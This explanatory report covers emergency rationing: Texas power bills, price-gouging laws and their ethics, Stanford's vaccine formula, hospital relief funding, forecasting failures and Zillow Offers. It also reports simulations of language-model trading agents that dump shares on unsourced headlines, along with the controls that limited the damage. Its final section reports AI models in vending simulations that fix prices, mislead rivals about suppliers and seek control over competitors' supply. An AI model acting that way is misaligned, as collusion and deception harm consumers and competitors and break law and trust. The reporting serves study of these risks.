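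The regulator refused to reverse the charges. KPBS (2021) reported on a Dallas resident whose monthly bill rose from $257 to over $10,000. Griddy went bankrupt, and the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement that cancelled its former customers' unpaid bills. Those who had already paid had to file claims in bankruptcy court. The Texas Court of Appeals held in 2023 that the regulator had exceeded its powers, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in June 2024 (Curriden, 2024, *Court Rejects Billion-Dollar Legal Challenge to PUC Rates During Winter Storm Uri*). Texas has since lowered the cap to $5,000. It also took steps to keep the riskiest tariffs away from households (E&E News, *Texas slaps down $9,000 power prices after blackout chaos*).

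### Did price-gouging laws make pandemic shortages worse?

Price gouging is raising prices in an emergency by more than law or custom accepts. If high prices ration goods and attract supply, laws against gouging should leave shelves emptier. Some American states had such laws before the pandemic, others introduced limits during it and a few had none, so economists could compare the states.

Rik Chakraborti and Gavin Roberts used internet searches as an indirect sign of shortage in *Anti-Gouging Laws, Shortages, and COVID-19* (2020). People who find hand sanitizer or toilet paper in their usual shop have little reason to look for it online. Searches for these goods rose more in states with anti-gouging laws than in states without them.

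In *Learning to Hoard* (2021), the same economists distinguished laws that predated the pandemic from limits that states imposed unexpectedly. They argue that people who have lived through earlier emergencies under price limits expect shortages, so they buy early and contribute to them. A third study, *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation* (2023), used mobile phone location data and linked the rules to more shopping trips, and so to more contact between people while the virus was spreading.

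These findings fit the theory, but they rely on searches, which measure what people wanted rather than what shops had in stock. Hurricanes also often hit several of the states with older laws, and people there may stock up out of habit regardless of the law. Large chains tend to charge similar prices across state lines and to avoid angering customers, so many held their prices even where no law required it, and toilet paper ran out there too. The laws may have made shortages somewhat worse, but they can't be the main cause.

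The studies also don't show how much extra supply higher prices would have attracted, which surely varied by product. Toilet-paper factories normally run close to capacity, so for some weeks a higher price could do little except discourage hoarding. That would still have been useful, since a family that buys a year's supply at $1 a roll might buy only a month's at $3. A limit of two packs per customer has a similar effect without the higher price, if shops enforce it.

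### Is it wrong to charge more in an emergency?

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends price gouging in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008), roughly as follows. Suppose Iris drives a truckload of ice to a town that has lost power in a hurricane and sells $2 bags for $10. Her customers would rather have the ice than the $10. Thousands of other people brought no ice, and hardly anyone blames them. It seems odd to say that Iris acted worse than they did, when she left her customers better off and harmed nobody. This reasoning relies on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, which holds that if it is permissible not to trade with someone, a voluntary trade that benefits both sides can't be worse. Zwolinski argues that Iris's conduct can be permissible, whether or not it is admirable, and that a law against it hurts the people it should protect.

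The argument applies better to Iris than to a local shop that already had ice in its freezer. Without the price rise, the shop would have sold that ice for $2, so customers who arrived early enough to get some are worse off than on a normal day. Zwolinski can answer that the shop had no duty to open at all. Many people would reject that answer if the shop were a town's only pharmacy.

Jeremy Snyder's *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009) objects to the practice on grounds of fair access. Even if each sale benefits both sides, the sales together can put essential goods beyond the reach of the poor. Suppose Jack needs ice to keep his insulin cold and has $8 left, while his neighbour would pay $15 to chill some beer. At $10, the neighbour gets the ice. Economists who call this efficient are measuring value by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. Snyder argues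 that equal respect for persons obliges sellers of essentials to consider who can still afford them. In his view, sellers may still pass on higher costs, and they can ration in other ways, such as by limiting how much each customer buys.

Zwolinski replied that a low price does not get the ice to Jack either. The ice goes to whoever arrives first, which favours people with a car and a free morning. Purchase limits weaken this reply because they stop the first few customers from taking everything. But they don't bring Iris's truck to town, so the disagreement depends partly on how many such trucks there are.

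Michael Sandel's *Justice* (2009) opens with sellers who charged $10 for $2 bags of ice after Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004. Sandel thinks that arguments about welfare and freedom miss part of what made people angry. He argues that they were also condemning greed, and that a good society pulls together in a crisis instead of letting people profit from their neighbours' distress. On this view, gouging damages civic virtue even when each buyer gains. The objection is awkward to apply to surge pricing because an algorithm isn't greedy, so it has to concern the people who decide what the algorithm may charge during an attack and how quickly someone will notice.

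Most people seem to share the anger. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). When asked about a hardware shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, 82% called the increase unfair. But 79% found it acceptable for a grocer who paid 30 cents more for each lettuce during a shortage to charge customers 30 cents more. People apparently think that a shop may protect its usual profit but not use a shortage to increase it, which is close to the rule in many gouging laws. Asked how a football team should distribute scarce tickets, 68% considered a queue the fairest way and only 4% an auction.

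A survey can't show that the majority is right, and the higher price achieves little in the shovel question. The shovels are already in the shop, and nothing suggests that charging $20 will quickly bring in more. Researchers could ask about a shop that charges $20 because it sent a van to the next town for more shovels. If most people accepted that, their objection would be to profit without extra supply, and Zwolinski would disagree with them less than it seems.

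Data could also help settle other parts of the dispute. Driver counts from Sydney and London would show whether surge pricing brought cars to people who were fleeing. Sales records matched with incomes would show whether the poor get more of a scarce good under high prices or under queues and purchase limits, which bears directly on Snyder's objection. Data can't determine how much Jack's need should count against his neighbour's $15, or whether profiting from someone's distress is wrong when that person ends up better off.

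## How did allocation and forecasting software cope with sudden changes in demand?

A hospital with too few vaccine doses, or a government with a relief fund, usually rations by formula. It turns recorded facts about each person or organisation into a score or a share, and distributes the doses or money accordingly. This can reach people who could never outbid others, but unlike rationing by price, it requires information about the recipients. Nobody records need itself, so the designer has to use a proxy, something easy to record that normally rises and falls with need.

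Suppose a charity divides blankets among towns in proportion to how many each town's shops sold last winter. The share of a town's need that the charity meets is then proportional to last winter's sales divided by current need. In an ordinary winter, that ratio is similar in every town. If a cold spell triples need everywhere, the charity runs short of blankets but divides them as fairly as before. If a flood triples need in only one town, that town gets a third as many blankets relative to its need as its neighbours do. Allocation by past sales therefore works better when need rises sharply everywhere than when it rises unevenly, as it does in most emergencies.

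### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, the hospitals and medical school of Stanford University in California, used a formula to rank its staff for the 5,000 doses in its first round of Covid-19 vaccinations. It had more than 1,300 residents, or doctors in training, and many of them were treating Covid-19 patients every day. Only seven residents were included in the first round, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Some senior doctors who had worked from home since March were also included.

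The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes the vaccine formula from a slide that the hospital confirmed. The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on factors including age, the prevalence of Covid-19 and state guidelines. Mary Leonard, the paediatrics chair, wrote that Stanford had intended to favour staff who were over 65, under 25 or from hard-hit communities. Most resident doctors are between 25 and 65.

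Residents also rotate between units, so Stanford's records listed no fixed place of work for them. According to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), they therefore scored zero points for location. If so, the scoring treated a missing location as no exposure.

The state's public health department, CDPH (2020), had advised hospitals to consider exposure at work first and age second. A score that adds points for each loses this order. Suppose age and exposure are each worth up to one point (these weights are invented, since the reports don't give Stanford's). Kate, a 68-year-old professor who sees patients by video, gets 1 for age and 0.1 for exposure. Leo, a 30-year-old resident on a Covid-19 ward, gets 0.2 for age and should get 0.9 for exposure, but he gets no exposure points because his location is blank.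 Kate ranks ahead, 1.1 to 0.2. Filling in Leo's location would only produce a tie, whereas following the state's order would put him well ahead.

*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) suggests that the formula aimed to prevent deaths more than infections, which is a reason to weight age heavily. If an infection is 50 times as likely to kill Kate as Leo, an early dose reduces her risk of death more than his, unless he is over 50 times as likely to catch the virus. But Kate can stay at home for a few more weeks and Leo can't. If he falls ill, he may infect patients, and his ward loses a doctor. A score based only on each employee's own risk of death omits these considerations. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that two other Californian hospital groups, UCSF and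 Kaiser Permanente, gave priority to staff with the most patient contact, and that UCSF included its janitors.

The software correctly applied rules written entirely by people, and Ross and Brodwin point out that the formula involved no machine learning. But when residents protested, a manager's reply suggested a malfunction: "our algorithm…clearly didn't work", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

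Leonard's account suggests that the leaders missed the problem because most residents were in line for one of the first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not realised that almost none were in line for one of the first 5,000. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that testing the tool on staff details beforehand would have revealed this very quickly. One resident said that people had reviewed the results several times, but that no department chair or chief resident had taken part.

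### Relief money for hospitals

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals had to pay for Covid-19 care while losing income from routine operations they had postponed. Congress created a relief fund, which grew to $178 billion, and left most of the allocation to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS distributed the first $50 billion based largely on past revenue. Nearly every hospital received 2% of its past net revenue, according to *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025).

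A hospital's revenue depends on its prices as well as its number of patients. Private insurers pay hospitals about twice as much on average as Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. If one hospital earns $20,000 a patient and another $10,000 for the same care, a grant of 2% of revenue gives them $400 and $200 a patient. Schwartz and Damico (2020), in *Distribution of CARES Act Funding Among Hospitals*, estimated this effect by comparing the tenth of hospitals that relied most on private insurance with the tenth that relied on it least.

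| | Most private insurance | Least private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Relief per bed | $44,321 | $20,710 |
| Operating margin | 4.2% | −9.0% |
| Unpaid care, as a share of operating expenses | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Teaching hospitals | 10% | 38% |

The amounts are estimates, calculated by applying the official formula to hospital accounts from 2017, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Revenue was a better proxy than these figures suggest, because Congress had said the money could also replace lost income. If every hospital loses 30% of its revenue, grants proportional to revenue replace the same fraction of each hospital's loss. HHS could also calculate such grants quickly. However, past revenue was a poor measure of how many Covid-19 patients a hospital was treating.

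Pragya Kakani and colleagues compared the funding with local need in the medical journal *JAMA*. Counties with the highest share of Black residents received $506 per resident, compared with $380 in other counties, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). Among counties with the same funding, however, those with many Black residents had more Covid-19 and their hospitals were in worse financial shape. One of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, explains in NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* that Black patients typically receive less treatment for the same diagnosis, so hospitals earn less from caring for them.

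*Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* found a similar mismatch in the routine subsidies for hospitals that treat many poor patients. Revenue probably understated need in these counties long before 2020. A flood in one town can make a good proxy fail, but the proxy HHS used to distribute $50 billion was already biased.

### Forecasts in March 2020

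Shops use forecasting software to decide how much to order, so a bad forecast can leave them with too little stock, which somebody then has to ration. In early 2020, demand changed so fast that products related to Covid-19 filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries in less than a week at the end of February, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

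A simple forecasting method shows why software struggles with this. Each week it moves the forecast a fraction *a* of the way towards the latest demand:

new forecast = old forecast + *a* × (latest demand − old forecast).

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week. Customers then want 300 a week for three weeks, and after that only 50, because their cupboards are full.

| Week | Packs wanted | Forecast with *a* = 0.2 | Forecast with *a* = 0.8 |
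|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 140 | 260 |
| 3 | 300 | 172 | 292 |
| 4 | 50 | 198 | 298 |
| 5 | 50 | 168 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 144 | 60 |

Both versions order too little during the rush and far too much just after it. The faster one recovers sooner, but in a normal year it would overreact to every random rise or fall in weekly demand. Software that records sales instead of demand does worse than either. If the shop stocks 100 packs during the rush, it sells 100, however many customers leave without one, so the forecast stays at 100 throughout.

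Companies reported similar failures. An online retailer found that its AI was ordering stock that no longer matched what people bought, according to Futurism. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection software, had to revise its models because surges in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies, which used to trigger alerts, had become normal (*New Behaviors Derail Old Training*). *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that Facebook's translation software encountered pandemic vocabulary that was new to it. These are anecdotes without error rates, and some come from companies that sell AI services. They show that models failed, but not how often or how much the failures cost.

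Amazon's staff overrode part of the company's ordinary stock system. On 17 March 2020 the company told sellers that its warehouses would give priority to incoming household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand goods until 5 April. Sellers of most other products could not send in new stock. The rule itself used a product's category as a proxy for need. The priority categories included beauty products but not office electronics, although millions of people were setting up to work from home.

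Amazon's recommendation software usually promotes goods that Amazon can ship itself, but that spring it seemed to promote sellers who handled their own deliveries. Outsiders couldn't tell whether staff had changed the software or it had responded automatically to longer delivery times.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow runs websites where Americans look for homes and check estimated home values. In 2018 it began to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them through a programme called Zillow Offers. An algorithm calculated the offers, with input from specialist pricing analysts.

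Zillow's profit depended on the price a home would fetch months later, after repairs. Suppose a home is worth $400,000, the model forecasts that prices will rise 1.5% a month, and Zillow needs five months to renovate and sell. The forecast sale price is about $430,900. If Zillow expects costs of $25,000 and wants a profit of $5,000, it can offer $400,900. If prices then stop rising, it loses about $26,000. Owners also tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low, so Zillow will buy too many of the homes its model has overvalued, even if the model is right on average.

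House prices rose exceptionally fast in the first half of 2021, and Zillow kept buying homes after the growth slowed. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter, closed its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

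Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers, according to a judge's summary of their complaint included in the company's filing with the US Supreme Court (Zillow, 2026). By early 2021 Zillow was behind its competitors and wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. The investors allege that it started "Project Ketchup", in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, which Zillow told investors was due to better pricing models and strong demand.

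Adding 7% to the offer in the example above gives these results:

| | Algorithm's offer | Offer raised by 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise as forecast | $5,000 profit | $23,000 loss |
| Prices stop rising | $26,000 loss | $54,000 loss |

With the higher offer, Zillow loses money even if the forecast is perfect. The actual losses were similar in size. According to the judge's summary, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and expected write-downs of up to $569 million, or about $32,000 each. It was reportedly planning to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the overpayment was about 8%. Managers allegedly added at most 7%, so the additions probably explain a large part of the loss but not all.

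The complaint also says that Zillow cut what it paid renovation contractors, so many of them turned down work and unfinished homes piled up. The delay made forecasting harder, because a model that overestimates growth by one percentage point a month is wrong by about 3% after three months and 7% after seven. Zillow itself had cited a renovation backlog when it stopped buying homes in October.

Management decisions probably contributed more to Zillow's home-buying losses than its forecasting model did. By its own figures, Zillow bought three times as many homes as it could sell. The model did not require purchases on that scale, and a poor forecast applied to a few hundred homes would have lost far less money. Opendoor, its larger rival, continued to buy homes through the autumn of 2021. But Zillow's model was also partly at fault, and forecasting was hard for everyone in the business, as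 Opendoor's heavy losses in 2022 showed.

No trial has tested the allegations about the raised offers. Zillow denied fraud and said it had disclosed the risks of a venture that "simply did not work out", according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. The Supreme Court declined Zillow's appeal in October 2026, and three weeks later the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle, according to Bishop's *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping* (2026). A court must still approve the settlement.

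### Who noticed, and what replaced the software

Stanford's residents found the problem within days because they worked together and could compare notes. Their chief residents wrote that Stanford's leaders had known of the error since Tuesday 15 December and had decided not to change the list. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford's chief medical officer, said that people had taken drafts meant for review as final lists, and declined to comment on when the leaders knew. Residents protested on Friday, the day of the first injections, and Stanford apologized the same day. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows (doctors in further specialist training) had received a dose. Stanford dropped the formula and asked department heads who was at highest risk.

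A hospital that received too little relief money could not tell from its own payment, because it could not see what others received per patient. Researchers needed accounts from hospitals across the country to show the pattern, and Schwartz and Damico published their analysis on 13 May 2020. HHS kept the revenue formula but added $21 billion for hospitals with many Covid-19 cases and $13 billion for hospitals that serve poor patients and earn little profit. It announced the last group of high-case hospitals on 17 July. These payments also had sharp cut-offs. For example, a hospital qualified as hard-hit if it had 161 cases by 10 June, but might not with 160.

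Buxbaum used those cut-offs to compare hospitals that narrowly qualified for extra money with those that narrowly missed out, 555 in all. The extra money improved hospitals' profit margins and cash reserves but had no detectable effect on their spending or care. Staff and equipment were sometimes unavailable at any price, so directing the money better may have done little for patients in the short run. The comparison leaves out the hardest-hit hospitals, where extra money might have mattered more.

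On 31 October 2021, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid for them. Zillow had stopped making new purchases two weeks earlier, but had publicly blamed the renovation backlog rather than its prices. It did not replace the software, and it expected to take several quarters to wind down the home-buying programme.

The improvised replacements had problems too. For a while at Stanford, some residents could walk up and get a dose while others had to wait. The clothing retailer Stitch Fix had less to improvise because its software recommends clothes to thousands of human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. When people began working from home and sales of yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350%, the stylists relied more on their own judgement until the software caught up, according to the company's director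 of data science. Stitch Fix was already paying those stylists in normal times, an expense that most companies use software to avoid.

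## How do language-model agents behave in simulated crashes and shortages?

Language-model agents haven't handled real money for long enough to have much of a record in crises, so the evidence on them comes mostly from simulations. The most detailed crash simulation is by Wang and Saxena, whose audit of academic trading designs had found no limits on losses or holdings imposed from outside the model. To test the effect of the missing limits, they asked three models how they would trade in a range of market situations, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded according to those answers. There is much less evidence on shortages, and it consists largely of anecdotes from simulated vending machines.

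### How three models reacted to falls and headlines

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold. The prompt gave recent prices, including a change of between −6% and +6% over the last five minutes, and showed whether the agent had just bought its shares or was already 3% down on them. Half of the prompts also included an alarming, unsourced headline about an official investigation into the company's accounts. Nine price changes, two kinds of holding and three companies, each with and without the headline, made 108 situations. Each model faced every situation three times, because its answers can differ between calls, which made 324 calls per model.

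The headline influenced the models' decisions more than the price did. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case that included the headline, even when the price was rising, and Luna sold in 77% of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. A person who thought the report had an even chance of being true might have sold half.

Without the headline, the models differed a good deal. Luna never traded on price alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if it was already losing money. After a fall, Gemini bought in up to 67% of cases if its holding was new and sold in up to 33% if it was losing money. A model like Luna can therefore start a fall by reacting to news but won't deepen one already under way, while a model like DeepSeek can do both.

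The wording of the headline made little difference. Wang and Saxena also tried headlines about a cut in the company's profit forecast and the resignation of its chief executive. They tested a longer prompt based on popular designs, in which analysts summarise the situation and a risk manager urges the trader to protect capital. Across these combinations, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the longer prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 cases.

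They then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. One was a fake press release in 2000 about the network equipment maker Emulex, which cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The others were the false 2013 Associated Press tweet, a fake 2022 tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon.

| | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
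|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, name removed | About 2% or less | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | About 2% or less | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The percentages show the share of decisions that were to sell. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the tweet and the Pentagon report, citing the need for confirmation as a reason in 307 of them. But it sold everything in response to the Emulex release.

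The original Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, but the version in the table says "the President" instead. Gemini sold in 96% of decisions with the changed wording and 28% with the original, where most of the replies in which it did not sell mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It apparently responded to a famous event in its training data, not to the plausibility of the claim. A developer who tested it only on the original tweet would have overestimated how sceptically it would treat new reports.

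### A market full of such agents

The simulated market trades one share, worth exactly $100, for an hour. Every second the price moves by

price change = *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise.

In calm conditions *λ* is $0.0004, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. When the price has been swinging, *λ* can rise to five times that, to imitate the loss of liquidity in May 2010. Value traders, who know the share is worth $100, counter the fall by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

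These numbers largely determine how far the price falls in a shock. If someone sells *S* shares a second, the price drops until the value traders buy at the same rate, which happens *S*/80 dollars below $100. Wang and Saxena's mild shock is a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. That should lower the price by $2.50, and the simulated price fell by 2.6%. Their larger shock, which resembles the 2010 crash, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. The same calculation gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%.

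This market has up to 800 agents, each starting with 300 shares. Each agent makes a decision every 240 seconds. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took slightly longer than that per decision when the researchers timed it. The decisions are staggered so that the agents don't all act at once. Each agent buys, sells or holds with probabilities taken from the earlier answers, without calling a model again, and these probabilities are adjusted for the latest price change and the agent's own losses.

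With 400 agents, the alarming headline caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in every run. The price fell by an average of 9.6% with DeepSeek's or Luna's decisions and 9.5% with Gemini's. Together the agents own 120,000 shares, the same number sold in the mild shock, but they sell most of them within about four minutes instead of ten. Under the *S*/80 rule, this would lower the price by about 6%, but the actual fall was deeper, probably because sales in blocks of 300 sometimes bunch together when *λ* is high. With DeepSeek's decisions, 200 agents caused a crash in 92% of runs, and 100 agents did so in only 2%.

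The agents also made crashes worse when there was no headline. This table shows how far the price fell in the 2010-sized crash when DeepSeek agents were trading.

| Agents | Time between decisions | Deepest fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.2% |
| 200 | 240 seconds | 13.8% |
| 400 | 240 seconds | 17.3% |
| 800 | 240 seconds | 23.7% |
| 400 | 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| 400 | 60 seconds | 35.9% |

Doubling the speed of 400 agents did slightly more damage than doubling their number. The outside selling lasts five minutes. An agent on a 240-second cycle decides once or twice in that time, and one on a 60-second cycle decides five times. With faster cycles, more agents sell while the price is still falling, and the value traders have less time to absorb each wave of selling before the next. If many developers speed up their agents to protect the owners from a crash, the crash gets deeper.

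The choice of model mattered as much as speed. With 400 Gemini agents the same crash reached 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect on it. Adding 300 DeepSeek agents turned the mild shock into a flash crash in 94% of runs, while it took 800 Gemini agents to reach 92%.

The agents' own investors also lost money, whereas a market maker that stops quoting in a panic protects its owner. In the larger crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at least 5% below their true value, and the investors ended 6.9% worse off than if they had held on.

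### Which controls helped

Wang and Saxena then switched on one control at a time. A freeze blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast within a minute, and it does not wait for the model. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it trading once it has lost 3%. A news check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The last control is limit up–limit down, the pause that US exchanges apply to shares of large companies. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and halts trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds.

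| 400 DeepSeek agents | Headline | Mild shock | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze, limits and second source | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked against all three shocks because it reacts to a fall in price, whatever the cause. It triggers when the price drops by more than three times the standard deviation of price changes in a calm minute. Given the noise in the simulation, that threshold is probably around 20 cents, so two or three agents selling in the same minute are enough to trigger it.

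That sensitivity also causes false halts. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not place new orders for about 24 minutes of a calm hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut the false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the hard limits also on, each shock still ended within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. Real shares would probably set off more false halts, because the simulated noise follows a bell curve and real prices make large jumps more often than a bell curve predicts.

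The hard limits worked more slowly because they did nothing until an agent had lost 3%. By then the price was near $97, and the agents that had not yet sold were also close to their limits and had to stop. The headline crash therefore ended at 3.6% on average, although the price still fell by 5% or more in 6% of runs.

An agent that reached its 3% loss limit stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this rule with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same limit, the price ended down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. As in forced liquidations, each sale lowers the price and triggers more sales, and soon nearly all the agents are selling together. Even at the calm value of *λ*, selling 120,000 shares at once would take $48 off a $100 share, and *λ* would rise. The freeze did not prevent this in the larger crash because stop-loss orders still went through, and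 all 150 of those runs collapsed.

The 450 shocks presumably come from running each of three models 50 times under each of three shocks. If so, the 50 that did not collapse could be all the runs of one combination, most likely Luna under the mild shock, where the price falls by only 2.6% and triggers no stop-loss. Real investors have bought at many different prices, so their stop-losses would be more spread out and the collapse would probably be milder.

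A halted agent leaves its owner holding shares that may fall further. In a simulated test of this risk, true bad news cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. However, the simulated price always returns to the true value within the hour, which favors holding. In a decline that lasts for months, an investor whose agent sold on the first day could do better than one whose agent stopped.

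Checking for a second source eliminated the headline crash but had no effect on the other shocks, where agents were reacting to prices. The check also has to work nearly every time. When it failed for half of 400 agents, 88% of headline runs still crashed. Adding the freeze and hard limits prevented those crashes.

The US exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sell over several minutes, so the five-minute average falls with the price and the band moves down too. In the larger crash, the pause halted trading twice per run and reduced the damage, but the price still fell further than it would have without agents. The freeze has an advantage over the pause because it measures the fall over one minute and blocks only the agents, though an exchange would find it hard to single them out.

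### How far the simulation can be trusted

Wang and Saxena also varied the extreme assumption that hundreds of agents share one model, one prompt and equal holdings. Mixing the three models barely changed the headline crash, but it reduced the larger crash with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents then ran on Luna. They also assigned the agents five investor types, such as a retired saver or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this cut the share of runs that crashed after the headline from about 90% to 4%, but 400 agents still crashed the market in every run. One of the types, the momentum trader, sells when prices fall. When it was included, 400 Luna agents turned the mild shock into a flash crash in every run, although Luna with the plain prompt had never sold on price alone.

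Timing made a larger difference. When each agent had its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four parts eliminated the headline crash with 200 agents but not with 400. In all 15 variations, the freeze and hard limits together kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without agents.

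The simulated agents follow a table of probabilities, so the models might have acted differently if they had seen prices moved by their own sales. A smaller test with live calls to Luna suggests they would not, since the headline crashed the market in nine of ten runs with 200 agents, the same number as with the table. The figures for price-driven selling are less certain because each is based on only nine answers per situation. Resampling those answers gave a range of 15.8% to 18.1% for the 17.3% result, but for 800 Gemini agents the chance that the mild shock became a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

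Every result depends on how much buying interest the simulation assumes. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the simulated price by 2.6%, as it might for a thinly traded company. With twice as many value traders, the larger crash with 400 agents reached only 8.6%, compared with 4.6% without agents. With half the original number, it reached 31.6%. Real buyers also don't know the true value of a share, and many of them left the market on 6 May 2010.

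In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause the headline crash. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of shares, while those accounts held about $1,700 on average in October 2026. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million of shares in a single company, equal to about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. A crash of this kind is therefore more remote than the number of accounts suggests, at least for a large company.

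The experiment also covers only one asset, so it can't show selling spreading from one market to another, as it did in 2010. None of the three models is among the strongest available in late 2026. And the agents couldn't look for confirmation of the headline before answering, though a real agent with web access could.

### Language models as sellers in a shortage

No comparable experiment seems to exist for shortages. The nearest substitute comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model manages a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, looks up products and checks its stock and money. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine and changing the prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and adds supply disruptions and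 adversarial suppliers. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

One Arena run included a small shortage, when GPT-5.2 ran out of stock and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to sell it some. According to the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 marked up its prices to exploit its rival's shortage. It also proposed a common price of $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks, and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones secret.

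The markup is the least troubling of these actions. It kept the rival's machine filled, and Zwolinski's defence of price gouging would cover it, since both sides gained from the sale. Some later models went further. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer in order to dictate its prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The two machines at the location would then no longer compete, and the seller who controlled the stock could raise prices at both whenever supplies ran short.

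Newer models have not steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. In separate Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, which gave it more opportunities to collude. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law but later moved towards similar arrangements.

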